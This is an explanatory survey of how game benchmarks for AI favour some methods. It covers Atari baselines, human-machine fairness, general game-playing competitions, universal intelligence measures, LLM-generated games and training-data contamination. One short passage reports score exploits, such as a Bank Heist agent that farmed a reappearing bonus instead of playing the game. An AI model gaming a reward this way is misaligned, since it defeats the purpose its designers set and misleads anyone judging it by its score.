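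EMPA had other help. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them on a screen. It also looked for the rules among descriptions written in the Video Game Description Language, the language such games are written in. Tsividis and colleagues say the deep learning agents aren't a fair baseline for EMPA, and they ran the comparison to see how much human-like knowledge might help. The result is good evidence that it can help a lot on games of this sort.

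Many situations in commercial games are easier for players who bring knowledge from everyday life. In River Raid, the player flies a plane up a river. Shooting a fuel tank earns points at once, while collecting it lets the plane fly further. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that the agents of the time didn't recognise fuel as something to collect, so they died early. A person who has driven a car would probably understand the tank immediately.

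Human assumptions can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made a game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. In commercial games, though, these assumptions probably help far more often than they hurt, because a company that wants people to enjoy its game has little reason to punish sensible guesses throughout.

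An evaluator could measure this advantage by testing every method on both the original games and redrawn copies. If a method's lead shrinks on the copies, it must have come partly from recognising things. This works less well for language models. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised noughts and crosses by leaving out its name and replacing X and O with B and W. Models played about as well as before, and in many cases they worked out from the rules which game it was and named it in their reasoning.

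### What Atari games have in common

Games for the same console also share a style. Bellemare and colleagues note that companies converted nearly all the arcade games of the late 1970s and early 1980s to the Atari 2600. The console's hardware kept every game simple. Most of these games are short and fast, and they award points freely.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) sorts the Atari games by how hard it is to discover what earns points. It counts a game as easy if an agent can reach a high score by usually choosing the best action it has found so far and sometimes acting at random. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) reproduces the list, with 36 easy games and 17 hard ones. Only seven of the hard games also award points rarely: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture.

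This mix suits methods that learn from frequent rewards. The 2017 paper tested agents that earn a bonus for reaching screens unlike those they have seen before. One such agent scored 15,807 in Private Eye, compared with 147 for the original DQN. It scored 1,356 to DQN's 163 in Venture, and 2,514 to DQN's 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. These agents also differed from DQN in how they learned from rewards, so the bonus may not explain the whole gap. In games with frequent points, such as Q\*bert and Zaxxon, a simpler version of the bonus slowed the agent's learning.

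An improvement confined to seven games out of 53 may not change the median. If game companies had made mostly slow adventure games for the Atari, the same bonus would have looked like a major advance. The classification is rough and measures difficulty for only one way of exploring, but it shows that this pool gives little weight to a skill that many other tasks need.

In eight of the 36 easy games, including Seaquest and Kung-Fu Master, an agent can maximise the score without doing what the player is supposed to do. The 2016 paper calls this a score exploit. Toromanoff and colleagues describe a Bank Heist agent that learned that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, and spent its training collecting that one bonus.

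### Which human sets the 100% mark?

A human-normalised score depends on whose play counts as 100%. Bellemare and colleagues averaged five attempts by a beginner and said they weren't trying to provide accurate human benchmarks. DeepMind's 2015 DQN paper published scores from more skilled players, which became the usual reference. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses them and calls them professional-human scores, while Toromanoff and colleagues call the same scores a beginner baseline.

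The table compares the best learning methods of 2012 with each reference. The percentages are approximate because each uses the random-play score published with its reference, and time limits and other conditions may have differed.

| Game | Best learning method, 2012 | Against the beginner | Against the 2015 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 987 | 211% | 9% |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 107% | 18% |
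| Seaquest | 665 | 1,160% | 1.4% |
| Boxing | 44 | −4,500% | 366% |

The learning methods were superhuman in Asterix, H.E.R.O. and Seaquest relative to the beginner, but far below human level in all three relative to the later reference. The Boxing result is meaningless because the beginner scored −2, worse than the −1 from random button presses, so the formula divides by a negative number.

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a much harder standard, the world record. They found records for 58 of the 61 Atari games they studied. On the usual human scale, the median record is about 4,400%. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) writes the new measure as

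(agent's score − random score) / (world record − random score)

Rainbow's median score was about 200% on the usual scale. Measured against the records, the same published scores had a median of 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games. By 2020, agents had passed the usual human reference on all 57 games, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that this wasn't superhuman performance, because agents remained far short of the records and learned much more slowly than people do.

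Using world records as the human baseline also introduces bias. A record is the best attempt ever registered, often by someone who played for several hours, while Toromanoff and colleagues score an agent by its average over 100 consecutive attempts. Few human players would average close to the record. Anyone who calls an agent superhuman needs to state whether it beat a beginner, a skilled tester or a record holder.

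The rules of play also affect scores. Many papers stopped each attempt after 30 minutes, too short a time for any player to reach some of the records. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for lost lives, its median score relative to the records dropped from 4.2% to 2.6%. That drop is almost as large as the gap they found between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules.

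Changing the baseline can also change which of two methods wins, because it changes how much each game counts toward the average. Suppose random play scores 0 in two games and a tester scores 10 in each. The world record is 20 in the first game and 1,000 in the second. Method A scores 20 in the first and 10 in the second, while method B scores 10 and 30. Against the tester, A averages 150% and B averages 200%. Against the records, A averages 50.5% and B averages 26.5%, because the second game's record is so high that the game hardly affects the average.

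### Seven kinds of unfairness

Even with an agreed human reference, the human and the machine may not be doing the same task. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a contest between them can be unfair, and most of the examples below come from that paper.

| Kind of fairness | Question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the same information? | OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2 could read the health of every unit in sight, while a person has to click on each one |
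| Output | Can both act in the same ways, at the same speed? | The same agents chose an ability and its target in one action, while a person needs key presses and mouse movements |
| Experience | Have both practised for the same time? | Atari agents often practise for weeks of playing time, while people learn many simple games in minutes |
| Knowledge | Can both consult the same material about the game? | The chess computer Deep Blue used stored openings and endgames, which tournament players may not look up |
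| Compute | Do both have the same computing power? | The Go program AlphaGo simulated future positions, while a person may not use spare boards to do so |
| Psychological | Do fear and tiredness affect both? | They affect only the human |
| Common sense | Do both know the same things about the world? | A person expects dragons to be dangerous and coins to be worth collecting |

One of their examples suggests that input can affect results. DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, beat two professional players in private matches while it could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from every player. DeepMind then made it move a camera around the map, as people must, and it lost a live match to one of the same players. But a single match is weak evidence, and the player had had a chance to learn from the earlier defeats.

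Trying to make a contest between a human and a machine fair in every respect leads to absurd results. When people compete, the rules usually equalise only input and output, and a better memory or steadier nerves count as skill. If the human may use every aid the machine has, the human could be relaying moves chosen by a copy of the same program. If the rules instead ban whatever looks like mere calculation, no program could win fairly, because everything a program does is calculation. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a contest can be completely fair only against a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They add that game results are still useful, and that researchers often follow a first success by removing the machine's advantages.

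In 2019 they could say that common sense heavily favoured people, but Sharony and colleagues' agent shows that an AI system can now benefit from it too. The list therefore also applies to comparisons between AI systems. For example, EMPA and Double DQN differ in common sense, and a language model may have been trained on strategy guides for a game that a reinforcement learning agent is playing for the first time. Evaluators can't easily equalize this prior knowledge, even if they give every system the same screen and buttons.

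### When a human bias is what the test needs

Some researchers don't want to remove the bias towards human knowledge. Ying and colleagues, who remade popular games for their AI GameStore benchmark, want to measure human-like general intelligence. They argue that the right test is the set of all games that people could make and other people could enjoy, with each game weighted by how likely people are to create and spread it.

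Sampling from all computable games instead would yield mostly games that nobody would build or want to play, so we would learn little from a system's score about how it copes with problems people face. Ying and colleagues also think that games people enjoy make useful tests because they are neither trivial nor hopelessly hard.

They base this on the theory that games are small models of real activities such as planning, trading, fighting and deceiving, which people invented and passed on partly as training. They cite evidence that many animals play and that playing games is associated with better spatial reasoning and attention in people. This evidence is about people and animals, and doesn't show that an AI system's score on games predicts what it can do elsewhere. People also enjoy games for reasons that have little to do with training, such as company or a run of easy rewards. The 100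 games that Ying and colleagues have built so far are mostly casual ones that players can learn quickly.

Their argument works if the aim is to measure human-like ability, because then EMPA and an agent guided by a vision-language model should get credit for using knowledge of what a key is for. But the same games have a method bias if the aim is to find the algorithm that learns best in unfamiliar conditions, such as controlling a new chemical process, where knowledge of keys and ladders doesn't help. Bellemare and colleagues created the Atari benchmark to evaluate general, domain-independent methods, which is closer to the second aim.

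Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) argue in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* that games haven't delivered on their promise as a route to general intelligence. Programs have mastered chess, Go, poker and the Atari games without gaining general ability. In their view, such agents are adapted to a particular game but aren't adaptive, and a perfect simulator of a game solves much of the problem for an agent that has one. Their remark that AI was nowhere near general intelligence dates from 2024, but this narrower criticism doesn't depend on it. Blüml and colleagues found evidence for the criticism when superhuman Atari agents performed worse on simplified versions of their own games.

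The objection applies most directly to agents that practise one game for a very long time. Ying and colleagues instead propose testing a system on a representative sample of games, with the same amount of play as a person. A system that learned many new games that quickly would have to be adaptive in a way that the Go and Atari champions were not. But it could still fail at tasks outside games, and their experiment doesn't answer the objection because it covers only games.

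Samothrakis and colleagues propose testing adaptation by changing the rules without warning. For example, a rook in chess might suddenly start moving like a bishop. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for situations like this, in which nobody can put a probability on what will happen. In one version of the test, an agent trained on ordinary chess would face chess variants and then poker or backgammon, with perhaps five to ten demonstration games and no simulator. This would be much harder to prepare for than a fixed list of commercial games. But AI researchers would choose which rules to change, so their habits could again favour some methods.

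## How do general game-playing competitions limit bias with unseen games?

General game-playing competitions test programs on games that the programs' makers haven't seen. This protects against tuning programs to the test games, no matter who wrote those games, but someone has to keep supplying new ones. In practice, AI researchers have supplied them, either by writing them by hand or by generating them with software.

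### Metagame

The idea of testing programs on unseen games goes back to Barney Pell, a doctoral student at Cambridge in the early 1990s. In *METAGAME* (1992), Pell argued that a program's wins at a known game such as chess were poor evidence of intelligence, because people had done most of the interesting analysis before the program made a move. A person has to choose what goes into the formula a search program uses to judge positions. If a program solves a game by listing its positions, a person has to work out how to list them and which to leave out.

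Even the learning programs of the time mostly improved by watching or playing skilled opponents. Pell's example was the passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop from becoming a queen. Two beginners that learned only from each other would seldom see a pawn become a queen, so neither would discover the value of a passed pawn. This was too pessimistic, since DeepMind's AlphaZero later mastered chess by playing against itself.

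Pell asked readers to imagine a researcher who will soon receive the rules of a game and have a fixed time to write a program to play it against strong players. The researcher earns money for each win or draw. Experts can hand over the best chess program if the game turns out to be chess, but they have little to offer for a game they have never studied. Pell took this as a sign of how specialised their methods were.

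To address this, he proposed that programs compete on new games, which a public generator would produce from a defined class. Developers would know the class but not the particular games. He suggested giving each program 24 hours to analyse the rules, 20 minutes to play each game and 3 minutes between games to learn from the result.

Pell considered asking people to write the games. Human designers could check in advance that their games were interesting, but developers would have to guess what the designers might invent, and he worried that this would cloud the research. Bellemare and colleagues, however, later wanted outsiders' games because they didn't trust researchers to set their own tasks. Developers can still tailor programs to the known distribution of tasks from Pell's public generator, as they can with the open version of Whiteson and colleagues' generalized environments.

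A researcher who builds a game generator still makes many choices about the games. Pell (1992), in *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games*, defined a class of two-player board games with no hidden information and the same rules for both sides. Checkers fits this class completely. Chess and shogi nearly do, though Pell found no natural way to include some of their more unusual rules, such as castling.

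The generator writes a game by making a weighted random choice at each point where the rules could differ. For example, it chooses a piece's type of movement by picking a leap (like a knight's) 40% of the time, a ride along a line (like a rook's) 40% of the time, and a hop over other pieces 20% of the time. Rules can be any length, but longer ones are exponentially rarer. With a 50% chance of stopping after each clause, half of the rules would have one clause and about one in a thousand would have ten.

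Pell's generator produced a game that he named Turncoat-Chess. Two players move slugs, termites and fireflies on a five-by-five board, and a player who has no legal move at the start of a turn wins. The simplest plan is to capture your own pieces with a firefly, then move it to the far side of the board, where it becomes the opponent's piece. The opponent can spoil this by handing over slugs, which are hard to get rid of. Pell worked out this strategy in 20 minutes. He hadn't picked the game from a large batch, since it was the first one the generator produced after a few system errors. Still, one game is little evidence that most generated games would reward good strategy.

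Pell also wrote METAGAMER, a program that reads the rules of a game in this class and builds its own way of judging positions. Pell (1993), in *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing*, reported that the general knowledge he had put into it was useful on games he didn't know in advance. He argued that strong play in such a contest is evidence that "the program, instead of its human designer" has analysed each game. That is fair for each individual game, but Pell had defined the class and supplied the general knowledge, so a person still did some of the analysis for the whole class.

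### When programs receive the rules

The Stanford General Game Playing Competition, a regular contest that began in the mid-2000s, gives entrants the rules of several unseen games. The rules are written in the Game Description Language (GDL), a logic language that defines objects, legal moves and the effects of each move.

Schaul and colleagues pointed out that a complete description of a game's rules favours reasoning over learning. A program that can work out the consequences of the rules can plan before its first move, while one that learns by trial and error gains little from them. Schaul and colleagues also noted that the competition had attracted rather few entrants.

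The format also suited programs with almost no knowledge of strategy. *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL* (Nielsen, Barros and colleagues, 2015) reports that agents based on Monte Carlo tree search came to dominate. This family of methods, which includes the UCT planner that did so well on Atari, needs little such knowledge. It needs a simulator, but a program that has the complete rules can build one.

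### When programs receive a simulator

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI), which began in 2014, uses arcade-style games instead of board games. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *General Video Game AI* that its founders believed the best way to stop researchers from engineering agents for particular games was to make doing so impossible.

The organisers write the games in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles* (2015), an earlier paper by Nielsen's group, includes a version of Missile Command that takes about 20 lines. The first lines list the kinds of object, which include cities, incoming missiles and the player's explosions. The next lines link letters in a level file to these objects. The lines after that set the effects of contact. A missile that reaches a city destroys it and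 loses the player a point, and a missile that touches an explosion disappears and adds two. The last lines end the game with a loss when no cities remain and a win when no missiles remain.

The competition groups its games into sets of ten, with five levels per game. Developers practise on public sets, while the organisers keep a validation set and a test set on their server. Before the deadline, entrants can see how they rank on the validation games but not which games those are. For the final result, the organisers rank the entries on each test game by how often they win, then by score, then by speed. The top ten on each game earn 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, so the scale of each game's score doesn't matter. The item response analysis of the 2015 entries found few levels on which weaker programs did better than stronger ones.

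In the planning contests, programs receive the positions of the objects and a forward model, but not the rules. The forward model is a simulator that lets them copy the current situation, try an action and see a possible result. They have 40 milliseconds per move. An answer that takes 40 to 50 milliseconds counts as doing nothing, and a slower one disqualifies the program. Perez-Liebana and colleagues acknowledge that the forward model favours methods that plan by simulation.

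YOLOBOT won four of the eight single-player planning contests held up to 2018. It is a "hyper-heuristic", a program that chooses which of several sub-agents should play each game. Even when the games are unseen, a developer who knows what arcade games in Video Game Description Language (VGDL) tend to look like can build a sub-agent for each type.

The learning track, which started in 2017, removed the simulator. That year, an agent had five minutes to practise on three levels of a game before playing two other levels. The 2018 version was a much weaker test of unseen games because the organisers published its three games in advance, withheld only three levels of each, and let developers train for as long as they liked.

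The organisers also ran OLETS, a planner with access to a simulator, on the same nine secret levels. It outscored the winning learner on seven levels and tied with it at zero on the other two. The winner did worse than random button presses on four levels and better on only two. DQN, one of the organisers' sample agents, scored 61.5 on a level that closely resembled a training level, ahead of OLETS's 41.7, but only −1 and 0.3 on that game's other two levels. The track had only two entries, both from one group, so these results don't show that planning is better in general, but they do show how much a simulator helps when an agent plays a level for the first time.

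### An average over every possible task

An organiser who can produce any number of games has to decide how often each kind should appear. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offered a principled answer, which was to test an agent on every task a computer could run and give simpler tasks more weight. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
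- μ is an environment, such as a game together with its scoring.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average, so the test should reward that expectation.

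The measure gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would earn a very high reward in chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter reason that Deep Blue would score below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

Nobody can calculate Υ, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Nor does it take account of how long an agent thinks. Schaul and colleagues therefore proposed a version that an evaluator could run:

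Υ̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ V_T(π, μ), summed over n sampled games

The evaluator draws n games at random, each with probability proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the game's complexity in bits. If only three games existed, with complexities of 10, 11 and 12 bits, their probabilities would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Because the sampling already favors simpler games, the formula takes an unweighted average.

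Schaul and colleagues replaced K with a measurable quantity, the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of the time needed to run it. T is a time budget, which each agent splits into a learning phase and an evaluation phase by choosing when to switch. Only the evaluation phase counts. A reasoning program can skip the learning phase, while one that evolves its strategy can spend nearly all its time there. This is a sensible way to avoid favouring either, although a short enough budget would still put programs that need to learn at a disadvantage.

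### How the language chooses the games

The length of a game's description depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter knew this but argued that it hardly matters. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so switching languages changes every game's K (the length of its shortest description) by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable languages.

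But K is an exponent in the formula, so if the constant is 10 bits, switching languages can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect on scores has essentially no limit. One of their examples is an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward forever or no reward at all. Some legitimate choice of language gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it starts with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't, whatever else it can do.

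Leike and Hutter also showed that for any strategy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a language under which it scores as close as you like to the maximum. Such a language gives enormous weight to an environment that cuts off all reward as soon as the agent departs from that strategy. They call these languages unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

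The weighting has critics too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weighting. Schaul and colleagues address the first objection by noting that complex games are far more numerous, so their combined weight is substantial. That weight depends on the language used to describe the games, which determines how many have short descriptions.

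The same effect occurs in real game languages. Schaul and colleagues report that a description of noughts and crosses takes two pages in Stanford's GDL but six lines in Ludi, a language built for generating board games. An evaluator who samples short descriptions more often would draw noughts and crosses regularly from Ludi and almost never from GDL. Some games cannot be described in a given language at all.

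| Language | Games it describes well | Games it leaves out or makes awkward |
|---|---|---|
| Pell's grammar | chess-like games with identical rules for both sides | games with hidden information or unequal sides |
| Stanford's GDL, as of 2011 | board and puzzle games | games with hidden cards or continuous movement |
| Ludi | board games that recombine familiar elements | everything except board games |
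| A language for Pac-Man-like games | chases on a grid of fixed size | everything except chases |
| VGDL | arcade games in which one character moves around and objects collide | games that don't depend on movement, such as most card games |

Generating games therefore moves the test-maker's influence from the individual games to the language and the probabilities for sampling from it. This makes it harder to plant an advantage in any one game, because a researcher who writes a language can't easily foresee each game that will come out of it. But a bias in the language affects every game the evaluator draws, and drawing more games won't average it out. Schaul and colleagues suggested running separate competitions with different languages, which would help if the languages have different biases.

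### Do designed games separate players better than random ones?

Schaul and colleagues wanted a language in which as many games as possible distinguish skilled players from unskilled ones. Nielsen and colleagues tested whether people are better than chance at producing such games. They wanted an automatic way to tell good games from bad ones, so that a computer could invent games. They guessed that a strong player does much better than a weak one in a well-designed game.

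In *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles*, Nielsen and colleagues ran seven programs on three groups of VGDL games. The first group had 18 games designed by people, mostly versions of arcade classics such as Pac-Man and Frogger. The second had 146 mutated games, made by randomly changing some of the rules about what happens when objects touch. The third had 65 games whose objects, rules and endings were all random. The table gives how often each program won and its average score, rescaled within each game so that 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest.

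| Program | Designed | Mutated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer (searches ahead, prefers unvisited places) | 0.80 (45%) | 0.84 (31%) | 0.62 (26%) |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 0.49 (25%) | 0.48 (15%) | 0.44 (28%) |
| Genetic algorithm (evolves sequences of actions) | 0.40 (15%) | 0.43 (13%) | 0.44 (25%) |
| One step ahead, by score | 0.41 (8%) | 0.44 (10%) | 0.39 (22%) |
| One step ahead, by positions of objects | 0.24 (11%) | 0.26 (19%) | 0.36 (20%) |
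| Random actions | 0.25 (6%) | 0.26 (11%) | 0.32 (21%) |
| Does nothing | 0.13 (6%) | 0.18 (10%) | 0.37 (18%) |

The designed games separated the programs better. Explorer's lead in score over the do-nothing program was 0.66 on designed games and 0.24 on random ones, and its lead in wins fell from 39 percentage points to 7. The do-nothing program won nearly one time in five on the random games. On the mutated games, Explorer kept almost all of its lead in score (0.65) but only about half of its lead in wins (21 points), presumably because those games inherited levels and goals that people had designed.

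Explorer could exaggerate the difference, because Nielsen and colleagues wrote it specifically for the arcade-style games in this framework. Without it, scores still follow the same pattern, with Monte Carlo tree search leading the program that does nothing by 0.36 on designed games, 0.30 on mutated ones and 0.06 on random ones. The pattern in wins becomes less consistent, with tree search leading by 19 points on designed games, 6 on mutated ones and 9 on random ones.

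The comparison also depends on which games the researchers left out. They started with 200 mutated and 400 random games, then removed those that ran too slowly or on which no program ever scored or won. They also dropped two of the 20 designed games as too monotonous. Because the random games that remained were the better ones, a comparison with all 400 would probably have favoured the designed games even more.

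In the follow-up paper, Nielsen and colleagues narrowed the designed games to 13 by excluding those that none of their programs played well, all of which were puzzle games. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a benchmark built this way would favor abilities that existing programs already have. Some random games also produced results similar to those of designed games, but the researchers found them trivial and aimless when they examined them.

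The result supports using designed games for a practical reason, since an evaluator needs fewer of them to tell strong players from weak ones. It does not show that designed games are fairer. All the programs with any skill planned with the simulator, and none was a learning agent. A game can also separate two methods widely because it suits one of them.

### Games written by a language model

Language models can easily generate games with some design behind them. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o1 to write 1,000 two-player games for its benchmark, gg-bench, each with a rulebook and working code. In one, Number Duel, players secretly pick numbers from their own sets and try to capture their opponent's. The models being tested receive the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves.

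Verma and colleagues created an opponent for each game by training a reinforcement learning agent against copies of itself. They saved the agent at four stages of training and kept a game only if one stage beat another more than 80% of the time. They used the losing stage as the opponent, which guaranteed that every game was winnable. The winning agents beat those opponents 91% of the time on average.

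Only 126 games passed this and the earlier checks for bugs and endless matches, and they weren't a representative sample of what o1 had written. Games about choosing and manipulating numbers rose from 20% of the total to 37%, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%. Verma and colleagues think number games are easier to program correctly. They also removed games with huge numbers of possible moves, such as word games, because the learning agent couldn't train on them. The final mix therefore reflects what o1 could code and what one learning method could handle.

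Each model played every game 30 times. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models that answer without extended reasoning won 7% to 10% of their matches. The reasoning models won far more often, with o3-mini at 31%, DeepSeek-R1 at 33% and o1 at 36%.

The highest score went to the model that had written the games. Each score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so the lead is too small to show whether writing the games gave the model an advantage. One way to test this would be to have several models write games and see whether each does best on its own. Verma and colleagues repeated the process with GPT-4o to see whether better models write better games, but only 10 of its 1,000 games survived. Eight of those were near-copies of noughts and crosses, so the model that writes the games can narrow a benchmark as much as the language they are written in.

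### Language models in the GVGAI framework

The GVGAI games are also used to test language models. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) translates the rules of 118 games into plain English and draws each screen as a grid of text characters. At each step, the model reads the rules, the grid and its own position, then chooses an action. By default, it does not see its earlier moves. It gets the rules but no simulator, the reverse of the planning contests.

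GPT-4o-mini won about 10% of its attempts overall and won none of its attempts on 477 of the 540 levels. The researchers then picked six games of varying type and difficulty and ran nine language models on them, with five attempts at each of five levels. The table shows the win rates of the three best language models, two search programs, and PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The last column is a plain average of the other six.

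| Program | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | Sokoban, human-designed levels | Sokoban, generated levels | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 68% | 76% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 0% | 44% | 0% | 52% | 72% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R3.2 | 28% | 0% | 60% | 24% | 56% | 64% | 39% |
| OLETS (search) | 100% | 56% | 68% | 0% | 24% | 76% | 54% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 100% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 24% | 32% |
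| PPO (learning) | 64% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% |

Gemini and OLETS tied on the average but did well in different games. OLETS was far ahead in Boulderdash, where the player digs through a cave while dodging falling rocks and fast enemies, and no language model won any attempt. Gemini was ahead in Escape and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place. Adding another game like Boulderdash or Escape would break the tie in favor of whichever system is better at it. Their conditions also differed, since Gemini had the rules and OLETS had the simulator.

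The two Sokoban columns use the same rules and boards of similar size, but software generated one set of levels and people designed the other. Gemini did best on the generated levels, and DeepSeek did best on the human-designed ones, which need longer plans and where careless moves do more harm. DeepSeek's lead there was six wins to one out of 25 attempts, so it may be due to luck. Still, the source of the levels made a large difference to every player's results, and both search programs won some attempts on the generated levels but none on the human-designed ones.

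Li and colleagues found mixed effects when they gave six of the models a history of earlier moves. In Aliens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate rose from 16% to 64%, while o3-mini's fell from 80% to 52%, which reversed their order. No change in win rate from adding the history was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A common cause of failure was walking into walls, which models did for an average of 137 consecutive steps in losses, compared with 14 in wins.

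Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is far from solved, but that conclusion applies to the models they tested, and scores are rising fast. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 3% on the same six games, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged 54%. The 118 games are also public, and many are versions of well-known arcade titles, so they no longer count as unseen. The framework can generate new games and levels, and an evaluator who wanted the original protection against prior exposure would have to use fresh ones each time, as the competition did.

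## Can popular games still test models trained on the internet?

A reinforcement learning agent starts its first Atari game with no knowledge of it, but the internet text used to train a language model may include the game's manual, several strategy guides and years of forum arguments. Researchers call it contamination when a test's content, or writing about it, is in a model's training data. The people who made the first Pokémon games in the 1990s had no AI method in mind, so those games are as independent of AI methods as any. But players have since written so much about them that a language model has a head start over a reinforcement learning agent, and perhaps over another language model trained on different text.

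Language models also need a harness, because they can't press a console's buttons themselves. Whoever writes the harness decides whether the model gets only the picture or a list of objects with coordinates, and can add a map, a route finder or a hint. These choices can affect the score even when independent designers made the game. A score on a famous game therefore reflects the model's ability, what it has read and the help its harness provides, and most work on such games is an attempt to separate these three factors.

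### Testing whether a model remembers a game

A model might have memorised the solution to a level of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, or it might only have picked up general advice, such as never to push a box into a corner. Memorised solutions spoil almost any test. General advice is harder to judge because people read guides too, but it does spoil a test of how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar game.

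Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *lmgame-Bench*, tested 13 models on six popular games and checked two of the games for contamination. For Super Mario Bros., they shuffled pictures from the first level and asked the models to put them in order, which should be easy for a model that has memorised the level. Only a few models got the order even moderately right, and their accuracy was only weakly related to how well they played.

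Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama told mostly through dialogue, gave a different result. Fans have posted transcripts of it online, and the models whose output most resembled these transcripts tended to score best. Hu and colleagues then masked the names, reworded the text and made the models reason explicitly. The link between resemblance and score disappeared, and the ranking instead followed the judged quality of the models' reasoning. The original ranking had therefore probably partly measured memory. However, Hu and colleagues changed several things at once, and a correlation across 13 models or fewer can shift by chance.

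They considered contamination negligible in the other four games (Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban) because these have so many possible positions that a model is very unlikely to have seen the one it is playing. But a model could still have memorised advice that helps from any position. For example, guides to 2048, in which players slide numbered tiles together, commonly recommend keeping the largest tile in a corner.

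Another approach is to disguise a game. Mańdziuk (2026) disguises games written as formal rules and asks four language models to list the legal moves and predict the next position, to test how much they rely on familiar wording. A thin disguise may not be enough, since models have recognised noughts and crosses from its rules alone.

### Ten games from the 1990s

In *VideoGameBench*, Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) asked models to finish ten commercial games with as little help from the harness as possible. Seven are public: Doom II, Kirby's Dream Land, Link's Awakening, Civilization, The Need for Speed, The Incredible Machine and Pokémon Crystal. The other three are secret and run on a private server. Another 13 games are available for development, much as Bellemare and colleagues set aside five Atari games for tuning.

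The model receives the raw picture and a short description of the goals and controls, and it can keep written notes. The rules forbid human hints, maps drawn over the picture and anything read from the game's memory. The software measures progress by comparing the screen with images from a walkthrough video. If the furthest matching image appears 4.8% of the way through the video, the model scores 4.8%.

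Seven models each played all ten games once, and 67 of the 70 scores were zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 4.8% on Kirby's Dream Land by reaching the first checkpoint, which gave them the best averages, 0.48%. GPT-4o scored 0.9% on Pokémon Crystal. A model can make some progress and still score zero if it doesn't reach the first checkpoint, but Zhang and colleagues also scored the runs by hand and found that no model got past the very beginning of any game.

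The models were slow as well as unskilled, and the action on screen had often moved on before they replied. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a Lite version that pauses while the model thinks. The best score rose from 0.48% to 1.6%, but Claude and Gemini improved only because their scores were averaged over three games instead of ten. They still reached one checkpoint in Kirby's Dream Land. The pause did help GPT-4o, which now reached that checkpoint too. The hand scoring also showed improvement that the checkpoints missed.

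These results suggest that reading about a game isn't enough to play it. In Link's Awakening, every model noticed that the way out of the first room was at the bottom of the screen, but then kept pressing "down" wherever the character stood. The models also had trouble with three simple practice games that the researchers wrote. Claude clicked all ten targets in one game, but completed only one of ten levels in another, where it had to drag a marker along a path. A researcher finished all three games through the same interface, so the interface wasn't the obstacle.

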